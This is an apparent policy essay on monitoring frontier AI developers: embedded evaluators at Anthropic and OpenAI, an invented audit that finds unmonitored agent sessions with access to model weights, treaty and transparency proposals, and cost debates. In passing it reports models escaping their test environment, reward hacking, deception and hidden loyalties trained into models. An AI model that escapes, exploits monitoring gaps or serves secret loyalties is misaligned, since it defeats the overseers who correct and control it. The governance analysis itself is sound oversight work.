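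The contract should protect the evaluators as well as the company. Evaluators would keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and take no payment that depended on their findings. A "safe harbor" clause would stop the company from suing them over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators center their work on trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. It also warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

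Companies have the most to lose from the publication of evaluators' findings and from escalation to government. GovAI considers an exit clause that would let a company block the findings and disclose only that a review had taken place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would let them withhold the reports the public most needs, so GovAI concludes that companies should not be able to block publication. It is more cautious about escalation, which it treats as a later step because companies may not volunteer for it.

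### An imagined assessment

This invented example shows how GovAI's recommended design might work. A developer called Larkfield signs a contract with an evaluation organisation, which sends four people. They get desks, company laptops and the same permissions as Larkfield's own risk team. They may not take copies out of the building, and none of them may join a competitor for a year. Larkfield has ten working days to correct errors in each report and to request redactions, but only on listed grounds.

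According to Larkfield's documents, its monitors check 99.5% of internal agents' sessions, which leaves 10,000 of the two million sessions each week unchecked. In an interview, an engineer mentions that overnight experiments run on an older system that the monitors may not cover. The evaluators ask for that system's logs. Larkfield refuses and, as the contract requires, gives its reason, which is that the logs reveal an unpublished training method. The two sides agree that the evaluators will read a random sample of the logs in a locked room. Most of the 10,000 unmonitored sessions turn out to come from this one system, where agents can access the model weights.

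With one security manager's knowledge, the evaluators instruct an agent on the old system to copy a dummy file labelled as weights. No alert appears. They tell Larkfield's head of safety the same day, and engineers extend the monitors within a week. The evaluators also recommend stopping the experiments whenever nobody is on duty to read alerts. The head of safety declines because this would delay the next model, so the evaluators take the disagreement to the board's safety committee. The committee pays for a night shift on weekdays but leaves weekends uncovered.

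The report comes out in April and describes the gap, the test, the repair and the uncovered weekends. Larkfield has removed a paragraph about the training method, and the evaluators state that this does not affect their conclusions. In a published reply, Larkfield promises weekend cover by June. The evaluators are still in the building in May, when they repeat the test and find that a software update has switched off the new monitors.

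Someone querying Larkfield's model from outside could have found none of this. Even so, the evaluators could not make Larkfield stop its weekend experiments.

### What the companies have promised

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which prompted the current commitments, argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wants evaluators embedded at every frontier developer, partly so that a company that slows down can know whether its rivals have done the same. The evaluators would also verify safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic unilaterally promised employee-like access, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, matched the promise the same day, September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

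The White House accord of September 29 is looser. Mascellino describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. A company could plausibly meet the external audit requirement without giving anyone employee-like access. President Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the six signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first board review by January 31. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

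Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

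OpenAI chose several smaller projects. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the grading).

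| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Company's right to redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Queries to the model and written answers | Only with OpenAI's approval | Part of the approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like and ongoing | Yes, with no company veto | Some sensitive material |
| OpenAI's four assessors | On site, within an agreed scope | Yes, but OpenAI can request delays | Confidential information |
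| GovAI's recommendation | Equal to comparable employees, and continuous | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Narrow grounds, with a statement of whether redactions matter |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, even if they plausibly satisfy the accord. The published terms support him, since a six-week review of one set of tests gives far less access than an employee has. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it could not examine.

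Anthropic's access terms are broader, but redaction can still remove much of their benefit to the public. Amodei's proposal would let a company remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Amodei's shorter list might also have allowed this, because much of the information at a company whose main asset is knowledge is commercially sensitive. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and whether its findings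 depended on it, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

### Guests with an examiner's desk

Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent. GovAI adds the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Advocates also borrow working methods from bank and nuclear supervision. The European Central Bank's inspectors get lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, and nuclear inspectors rotate between plants so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

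METR's team at Anthropic lacks the legal authority that federal inspectors have in other industries. Federal rules entitle a resident nuclear inspector to the same access as regular plant employees, and federal law lets a national bank examiner question the bank's officers under oath. A company cannot dismiss these officials because it dislikes their findings. American meat plants may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, whereas Anthropic could continue training if METR's team left.

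Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also doubts METR's independence and staffing. Advocates can reply that expelling evaluators after such public promises would warn customers, legislators and the company's own staff. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep them, but a company could avoid the embarrassment by gradually narrowing their access or letting a contract lapse. California's proposed ASSURE Act would make this harder, because the state, not the company, would assign the evaluators.

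## The case for opening AI research to rival countries and the public

A state can assign evaluators only to AI companies under its jurisdiction, so California cannot place them in a Chinese developer. Some researchers therefore argue that monitoring within one country cannot stop a race between countries, and that rivals will slow down only if they can see each other's work.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that national rules work tolerably well for the use of AI, since France can protect its citizens' privacy whether or not America does the same. The rules work badly for development, because a country that restricts its own companies may fall behind one that doesn't. Governments also tend to exempt their own defence research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the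 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next contender would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The idea of an AI race between the United States and China assumes that both countries are pursuing the same goal. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* casts some doubt on that, because human-level general AI seems less central to the thinking of China's leading developers, and Beijing treats AI as a means rather than an end. If so, American companies could slow down with less risk than they think. But Washington would be guessing at Beijing's intentions, and seeing into Chinese projects would help it check whether it had guessed right.

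### A treaty to halt the most advanced training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until someone knows how to do it safely. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections.

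The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the treaty's limit. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspection, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Smaller runs would not need permission.

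To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites under continuous inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The draft exempts smaller clusters because 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

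Better algorithms would undermine that calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and the same sixteen chips could train it in nine days.

The treaty would therefore restrict research as well. Countries would have to stop work that brings general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or makes it much cheaper to train, and nobody could fund, teach or publish anything the technical body prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies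 employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

Under this treaty, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments but share little with the public. It would publish detailed results of its model tests only if its director thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

A weakness of the treaty's inspection rules is that the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours, but the executive council has to approve each of these inspections by consensus. Both countries would still have their spies and satellites, and a veto would look suspicious. The treaty also allows a country with credible evidence of a breach to sabotage or even bomb the facility as a last resort, but an air strike based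 on suspicion is a dangerous substitute for an inspection.

Scher and colleagues conceded that under their treaty, countries would forgo useful AI, industry would bear costs, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak sensitive information. They saw no political will for the treaty in 2025 and suggested that countries start with confidence-building and transparency measures.

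### AI 2040 and its four options

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) would let AI development continue, but slowly and openly. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast that AI would rapidly take over AI research. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal would prohibit sudden leaps in capability driven by automated AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which covers an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors.

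Any version of the deal must let each government verify the other's conduct, keep the model weights safe from foreign intelligence services, and preserve ordinary people's access to advanced models. The plan considers four arrangements that would meet these requirements.

| Option | Who can see the research | New training runs | Algorithmic progress expected to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | Yes | About 67% |
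| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site, with reports for outsiders | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave the site or send information out | Yes | About 14% |
| A halt | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | None, because there is no new progress |

Under filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors would work alongside the researchers and write reports that both governments could redact before release. Researchers could go home, and most leaked algorithms would get out through what they remembered. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications. Because someone could hide a copy of the model weights even in the auditors' reports, governments would have to rely on auditors who could tell them almost nothing.

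A halt would need declarations of compute and physical inspections, but no access to anyone's algorithms. It resembles the draft treaty. The *AI 2040* scenario includes a halt of about six months in 2029 and treats a longer one as a separate plan, Plan S, which one author says might even be better than Plan A.

The project calls its leak percentages very rough guesses and says its members are not security experts. If the guesses are anywhere near right, though, filtered transparency is a poor trade-off, because it would leak about 70% as much algorithmic progress as total transparency while keeping most outside scientists from examining the work. Algorithmic security would leak much less, but only by confining researchers under conditions that few would accept. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some improvements lie in large datasets, parts of which would remain closed.

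### How total research transparency would work

Plan A recommends total research transparency and would divide the world's AI data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres would run only approved models, for uses such as chatbots and most AI agents. Anyone could send them requests, but only verified model outputs could come out. Research data centres would run training and experiments. Tech companies would still own them, but several companies' centres would share a campus, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure each company logged what it did.

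The logs would go into two databases on the campus. The closed one would hold the model weights, the models' internal activity, some of the training data and some of the training settings. No human, including the companies' own researchers, could look at it directly. An open internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning.

A third, public database would record all information that entered or left the campus. A member of the public could ask an AI to search the internal records and write a report on, say, a new training method, and the report would also be public. Outsiders could also buy compute on the campus, watch training runs and experiment on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

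To protect the weights, the plan caps all information leaving a research campus at about one megabyte a second and auctions off the capacity. The cap would slow theft but not prevent it, since one terabyte of model weights could leave in less than twelve days if a single buyer had all the capacity. That buyer would have to outbid everyone else, however, and all outgoing data would be on public display, so the plan's security depends largely on whether anyone could recognise disguised weights.

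### What openness is meant to achieve

Companies now compete largely through their algorithmic secrets. Plan A argues that they would have much less reason to race for the next improvement if every improvement became public at once. In its example, models reason in readable text that people can check, but a company might want to develop models that reason in unreadable internal numbers, for fear that a competitor will do it first. With total transparency, the company could see whether any competitor was trying, and it would gain little by going first because the others would copy the result. With filtered transparency, it would again be tempted to develop such models, and it would also have a reason to persuade its regulator that the method is safer than it looks.

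This seems right about algorithms, but companies also compete over other things. The project estimates that about a third of algorithmic progress would not leak even under total transparency. Companies could still race to improve their private data, and countries could still race to acquire chips unless the deal limited these too.

Openness should also lead to better regulation, which is the main reason the project recommends it. Officials now depend on a company's own staff to judge whether its new training method is safe. Letting rival companies examine the method would help, because they would readily report a competitor's recklessness. But they might all play down a danger that called for industry-wide rules. If the evidence were public, academics, courts and independent researchers could judge it too. Many more people could also work on making advanced models safe. Cheating would be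 harder as well, because a cheat would have to guess what thousands of strangers might look for in the logs, rather than just a few overworked auditors.

Proponents also expect openness to expose hidden loyalties. A company could train a model to secretly favour the company's interests, or a government could order it to do so. Whoever controls such a model could then influence the armies, ministries and businesses that rely on it. If the campus logged and published each step of training, people could trace where the loyalty came from. Hiding it would take collusion between the American and Chinese governments. Confidential audits offer weaker protection, because the auditors may be busy with something else or may share the bias that a company is training into its model.

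Both this benefit and the effect on racing depend on the logs being complete. Some of the training data, which is an obvious place to hide a loyalty, would be in the closed database. Outsiders would have to find any hidden loyalty through experiments on the model or trust that the auditors' systems had caught it.

### Drawbacks and the danger of publishing algorithms

The project concedes that total transparency would help covert projects by giving them most new algorithms. It accepts this because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects, and it hopes to limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them. A company that tests its model for deception today can keep a bad result private, but under Plan A the result would be public, so a cautious manager might not run the test. The project also expects leading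 AI companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose the idea.

One critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that publishing research freely could be fatal, because someone may discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Once that algorithm was public, inspecting data centres could not contain it. The critic would open American and Chinese laboratories to officials from the other country, but would let only researchers with security clearances learn of new methods, and would make it a crime to pass them on.

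Another participant replied that secrecy would not solve this problem for long. Both governments would know the efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. The critic granted that the world would still be in great danger, but thought any delay was worth having. A co-author of the plan said he was open to stricter limits if governments had the will for them, though he worried restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

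The draft treaty forbids publishing much the same research that Plan A requires to be made public. The treaty's rule makes more sense if a small group could soon build something catastrophic from a published idea. Plan A's rule makes more sense if dangerous models will still need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find, and if the more likely disaster is a few officials and companies making a bad decision in private.

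### Cotra on how much openness would help

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, welcomed the plan after months of trying to assess the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the assessment, but METR had to show in advance how each question bore on that risk. It could ask about known concerns, such as whether a model reasoned in unreadable numbers, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever sounded odd. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

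Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. When they could talk to more of their peers, considerations came up that they had missed. Cotra argues that with total research transparency, scientists could think aloud with anyone from the first day and wouldn't have to know beforehand which facts would matter. Regulators could also use broader rules, because many informed people, including competitors, would notice when a company broke the spirit of a rule.

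But she calls total transparency "a very tall order". It would force some of the world's most powerful companies to destroy most of the value of their intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for something more limited, built on third-party auditing, and is hopeful about embedded assessments. METR does this kind of work itself, so her willingness to call it second best is more persuasive. She says anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

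### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that these are the terms most likely to make Washington refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections would not settle the dispute, because it is about who ends up more powerful.

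*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* praises the plan for letting people outside AI companies understand how models are trained, but objects that it lacks a way to settle disputes. The plan would let each country destroy the other's AI compute if it accepts losing its own, but includes very little about how the two would resolve a disagreement before that point. In the scenario, countries ban a training practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. An ordinary treaty would give them a procedure for settling disputes, such as the World Trade Organization's. Without one, a government has to worry that its rival will threaten destruction over something unrelated to AI safety. Nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to detect a launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous.

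A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt any better procedure. He thinks that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation, even if countries had to work out how to settle disputes as they arose. That may be true once a deal exists, but it gives a nervous government little reason to sign one.

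The same critic doubts that China would see a need for such an invasive deal. They estimate America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and note that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity generation. The author conceded that Beijing would have less reason to want a deal if China were catching up, but added that Washington would then have more. There may be a point between these cases where neither side is sure of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states accept limits most readily then, because each might turn out to be the loser the limits protect.

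### Three regimes and the monitoring they need

There are other ways to govern AI internationally besides these two proposals. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare several designs, and the main ones differ greatly in how closely the great powers would have to watch one another.

| Regime | What it restricts | What outsiders must be able to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Access by countries outside a small club | Chips and other goods crossing borders | Club members can still race |
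| Verifiable limits | Development everywhere, including in great powers | What each country does with its chips | Great powers may refuse the inspections |
| International monopoly | Advanced development by anyone except one international body | Whether anyone else holds the key inputs | One country might capture the body |

Non-proliferation has the best record, since great powers have long cooperated to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries would get some of the benefits of advanced AI in return for not building it. Tracking shipments between countries is easier than finding out what a government does inside its own borders, and the great powers might have to reveal little more to each other than their military doctrines. But non-proliferation would leave the United States and China free to compete, so it would be enough only if the temptation to take risks faded as the technology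 matured. That happened with nuclear weapons, because a country that could already survive an attack and retaliate gained little from one more warhead, but nobody knows whether it will happen with AI.

The draft treaty and Plan A rely mainly on verifiable limits, though the treaty would also deny chips to countries that stayed out. Inspectors would have to discover a breach early enough for other countries to stop it before the balance of power changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of great powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case because its great-power members had nuclear weapons as a substitute. It also had no verification, and the Soviet Union violated it.

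Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, under which inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. This shows that rival countries can tolerate foreign inspectors on their territory. It is weaker evidence that they would stop developing a technology, since START I let each side keep up to 6,000 deployed warheads.

A monopoly would need less intrusive inspections than verifiable limits would. If one international body held the chips needed for the most advanced AI, inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody else had enough of them, rather than judge whether a particular training run was allowed. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy, used similar reasoning to conclude that inspections alone could not provide security. It proposed an international authority that would control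 uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. Governments never adopted the plan, and an AI monopoly would face the same reluctance to give so much power to a body that a rival might take over.

Total research transparency also has a precedent from those years. The physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share nuclear secrets with the Soviet Union and hoped for an "open world", in which countries would keep no secrets and so have no cause to suspect each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI if the technology leads to the discovery of weapons that nobody can defend against, because one malicious person could then do enormous damage. They also warn that limits on development could keep many competitors close to a breakthrough, each with a reason to cheat. Plan A would deliberately bring competitors closer together. It argues that several near-equal developers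 in different countries are the best protection against one of them dominating the rest.

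## The case that monitoring costs too much and gives the state too much power

Monitoring gives someone, often a government, new power over AI developers, and sceptics worry about how officials will use that power. They also argue that monitoring is expensive, that it favours big companies, and that too few people know how to do it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether a technology could be so dangerous that governments would need to watch everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck rather than care. An atomic bomb requires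 several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If it had required only glass, metal and a battery, no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the ingredients.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, or solve the most serious problems they share with other states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether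 the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom finds it plausible that if a weapon that could destroy a city were easy to make, more than one person in a million would use it whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, and the police would have to stop them before they acted. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output and might save more than that on ordinary crime.

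In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom warns that a mass surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything provocative. Even a system that a government built and kept in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Waiting is also dangerous, because the system would take years to build, and a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom does not judge which side of the argument is stronger. People often take the paper for a defence of such a system, but he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

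This argument only partly applies to AI. Bostrom proposes universal surveillance mainly for weapons that lone individuals could make. He lists AI among the technologies that might instead tempt states to strike first, and for those he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make things worse. As long as building a dangerous model takes a frontier developer's resources, his narrower suggestions are more relevant, because monitoring frontier developers is much closer to them than to the neck tags. His suggestions for biology include tracking key materials, monitoring scientists in certain laboratories, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs their own machine.

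### The R Street study

Thierer (2023) rejects mass surveillance even as a remedy for catastrophic risks. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published his paper, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. Thierer writes that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance is worth the sacrifice. This misstates Bostrom's paper, which reaches no verdict. A reader of Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), an essay Thierer quotes on the danger of global totalitarianism, complained that critics often misread Bostrom this way. Thierer's objections to mass surveillance do not depend on his reading of Bostrom.

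He asks who would set up, fund and run a worldwide surveillance system. He argues that no global body could persuade every government to let it watch all scientific work in real time, and that the system would miss some places anyway. This argument is convincing against worldwide surveillance but much weaker against monitoring by a state like California, which can question companies in its own territory without asking anyone else.

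Thierer also doubts that governments can control compute. He argues that uranium is hard to obtain and has few uses, while data and processing power have many legitimate uses, and people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. The point about home research holds for AI research in general, but frontier training runs can't be done that way.

His argument about research is stronger. The same science underlies helpful and harmful robots, so inspectors would have to examine all of it and judge its possible uses. Scientists who feared losing trade secrets or annoying an official might abandon projects that would have reduced other risks. The draft treaty on superintelligence would suppress some research deliberately. Disclosure laws and embedded evaluators don't forbid any research, so they should discourage less of it. Researchers may still avoid experiments that could produce embarrassing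 results if outsiders will read them.

Instead of surveillance, Thierer recommends constant communication among governments, companies and professional bodies, supported by informal norms. He accepts that some of Bostrom's other measures might have merit against killer robots, including deterring wrongdoers by making them more likely to be caught. But catching them would require some monitoring.

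### From data centres to everyone

Some sceptics might accept inspectors in a few large data centres if they trusted governments to stop there. But they expect that each extension of surveillance will make the next one easier and that none will be reversed.

They have a technical reason to expect this. Better algorithms would undermine California's compute threshold just as they would the draft treaty's. At the same assumed rate of improvement, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and sixteen H100 chips could perform that many in two years. Developers may also learn to train large models across many small sites connected by the internet, which would be less efficient but harder to detect. To keep monitoring dangerous capabilities, a government would then have to inspect small companies and eventually homes.

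Engineers might limit the intrusion by designing chips that prove how much training they have done without revealing the data. These designs still require solving open research problems, and a government in a hurry might choose something cruder. Sceptics also fear the power to decide which models may exist. If most important work comes to depend on AI, that power could affect what everyone can do. Bostrom himself quotes a warning from 2013 that an architecture of surveillance, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle".

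Defenders can reply that current proposals cover few sites and few companies. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers, and embedded evaluators work at only a handful of companies. Even the draft treaty exempts clusters of 16 H100s or fewer. Extending any of these rules to private homes would take a new law, which opponents could fight. They have won such fights before, as when American officials sought government backdoors into encrypted systems in the 1990s, a plan Thierer compares to Bostrom's, but never obtained a general requirement. Large developers will also probably reach a dangerous capability years before hobbyists do, so watching those developers could give society time to prepare other defences.

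This reply holds for today's laws but may not hold for later ones. About fourteen months after California's governor signed SB 53, the ASSURE Act proposed lowering its compute threshold tenfold, although it would still apply only to developers of very large models. Legislators could resist this kind of expansion by making monitoring powers expire unless renewed, or by forbidding officials to use them on individuals. But they might abandon such limits after an attack by someone who had trained a catastrophic model at home. Bostrom suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, but people would then have to accept a known danger now to avoid a speculative one later.

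### What monitoring and neglect have cost

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 provides some of the few public figures on cost. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company slowed model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, says that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds estimates of the compute involved.

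| Cost | Amount | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first embedded assessment | One evaluator for three weeks | METR, which did the work |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Apollo Research |
| AI-assisted analysis in the outside investigation of the incident | About $400,000 in API credits | Reported by GovAI |
| Compute for OpenAI's own investigation | $4 million to $15 million | Outside experts who spoke to Fortune |
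| New security controls | An average of 20% more compute for some parts of training | OpenAI |
| Delay | Two weeks without reinforcement learning, and a longer hold on the largest run | OpenAI, as reported by The Verge |

OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" upgrading its security. It also told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so the whole cost should not be attributed to the incident. GovAI, however, quotes OpenAI on "great cost and delays to frontier research" and attributes both to the incident.

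The 20% figure is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the small sums spent on evaluators. If a developer has a training budget of $1 billion and spends half of it on work that needs the new controls, the extra compute would cost $100 million. That money wouldn't go to outside evaluators, but their findings could oblige a company to spend it.

Neglecting security may also have delayed OpenAI, and for longer than more careful tests would have. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's own report acknowledges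 that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI could have provided much of the missing protection by doing its own monitoring. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called constant checks of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Outside evaluators take up more of a company's time, because its engineers, lawyers and managers have to vet them, equip them and supervise their access. GovAI expects the benefits to substantially outweigh this burden. It points out that companies already do much of this work for new employees, and that the evidence evaluators gather can help with the reports SB 53 requires. Standard contracts and a single liaison at the company would also save time.

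Whether monitoring pays for itself depends on whose losses count. Suppose that reporting and hosting evaluators cost a company $5 million a year, and that a serious incident would cost it $50 million. If monitoring stops 21% of incidents, the invented rate used earlier, it saves the company an average of $10.5 million for each incident that would otherwise happen. The company breaks even only if it would otherwise have about one such incident every two years. But if each incident also costs other people $150 million, the total saving rises to $42 million, and one incident every eight years justifies the expense. A company that considers only its own losses will buy too little monitoring, which is an argument for legal requirements.

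Delay could become the largest burden if companies had to wait for permission to release a model. Thierer says that such rules deprive people of new products, raise prices and slow economic growth, and he cites historians who blame regulation for holding back nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. This is a serious objection to approval rules like the MONITOR Act's, but it applies less to disclosure laws and embedded evaluators, which need not delay a release unless someone finds a problem.

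### Large companies and their smaller rivals

Monitoring can protect large companies from competition because many of its costs are the same whatever the company's size. Every developer needs lawyers who understand the rules, staff who write the reports, and secure places for evaluators to work. If this comes to $5 million a year, it would take 25% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. Investors might decide the start-up isn't worth funding. This is why some people suspect that Anthropic's calls for regulation would help Anthropic.

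Size thresholds remove most of this burden from small companies. A developer just over SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue on the same $5 million of work. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers would have auditors judge whether their safety practices are adequate, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026).

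Thresholds also create gaps. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for monitoring, not the danger of what it builds, so a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing could train a powerful model and avoid the heavier duties. Exempting unreleased models would also save money, but it would leave a considerable gap. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face incident. Combining compute and revenue thresholds, with lighter duties for developers that meet only the compute threshold, is probably the best available compromise, and SB 53 already works roughly this way.

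Voluntary monitoring has the opposite effect on competition, because it penalises the companies that accept it. Besides the legal risk already mentioned, they face expenses and delays that rivals can avoid by refusing. GovAI warns that the legal and reputational risks could deter companies from taking part, or lead those that do to offer less access. Even a legal requirement might not cover foreign rivals.

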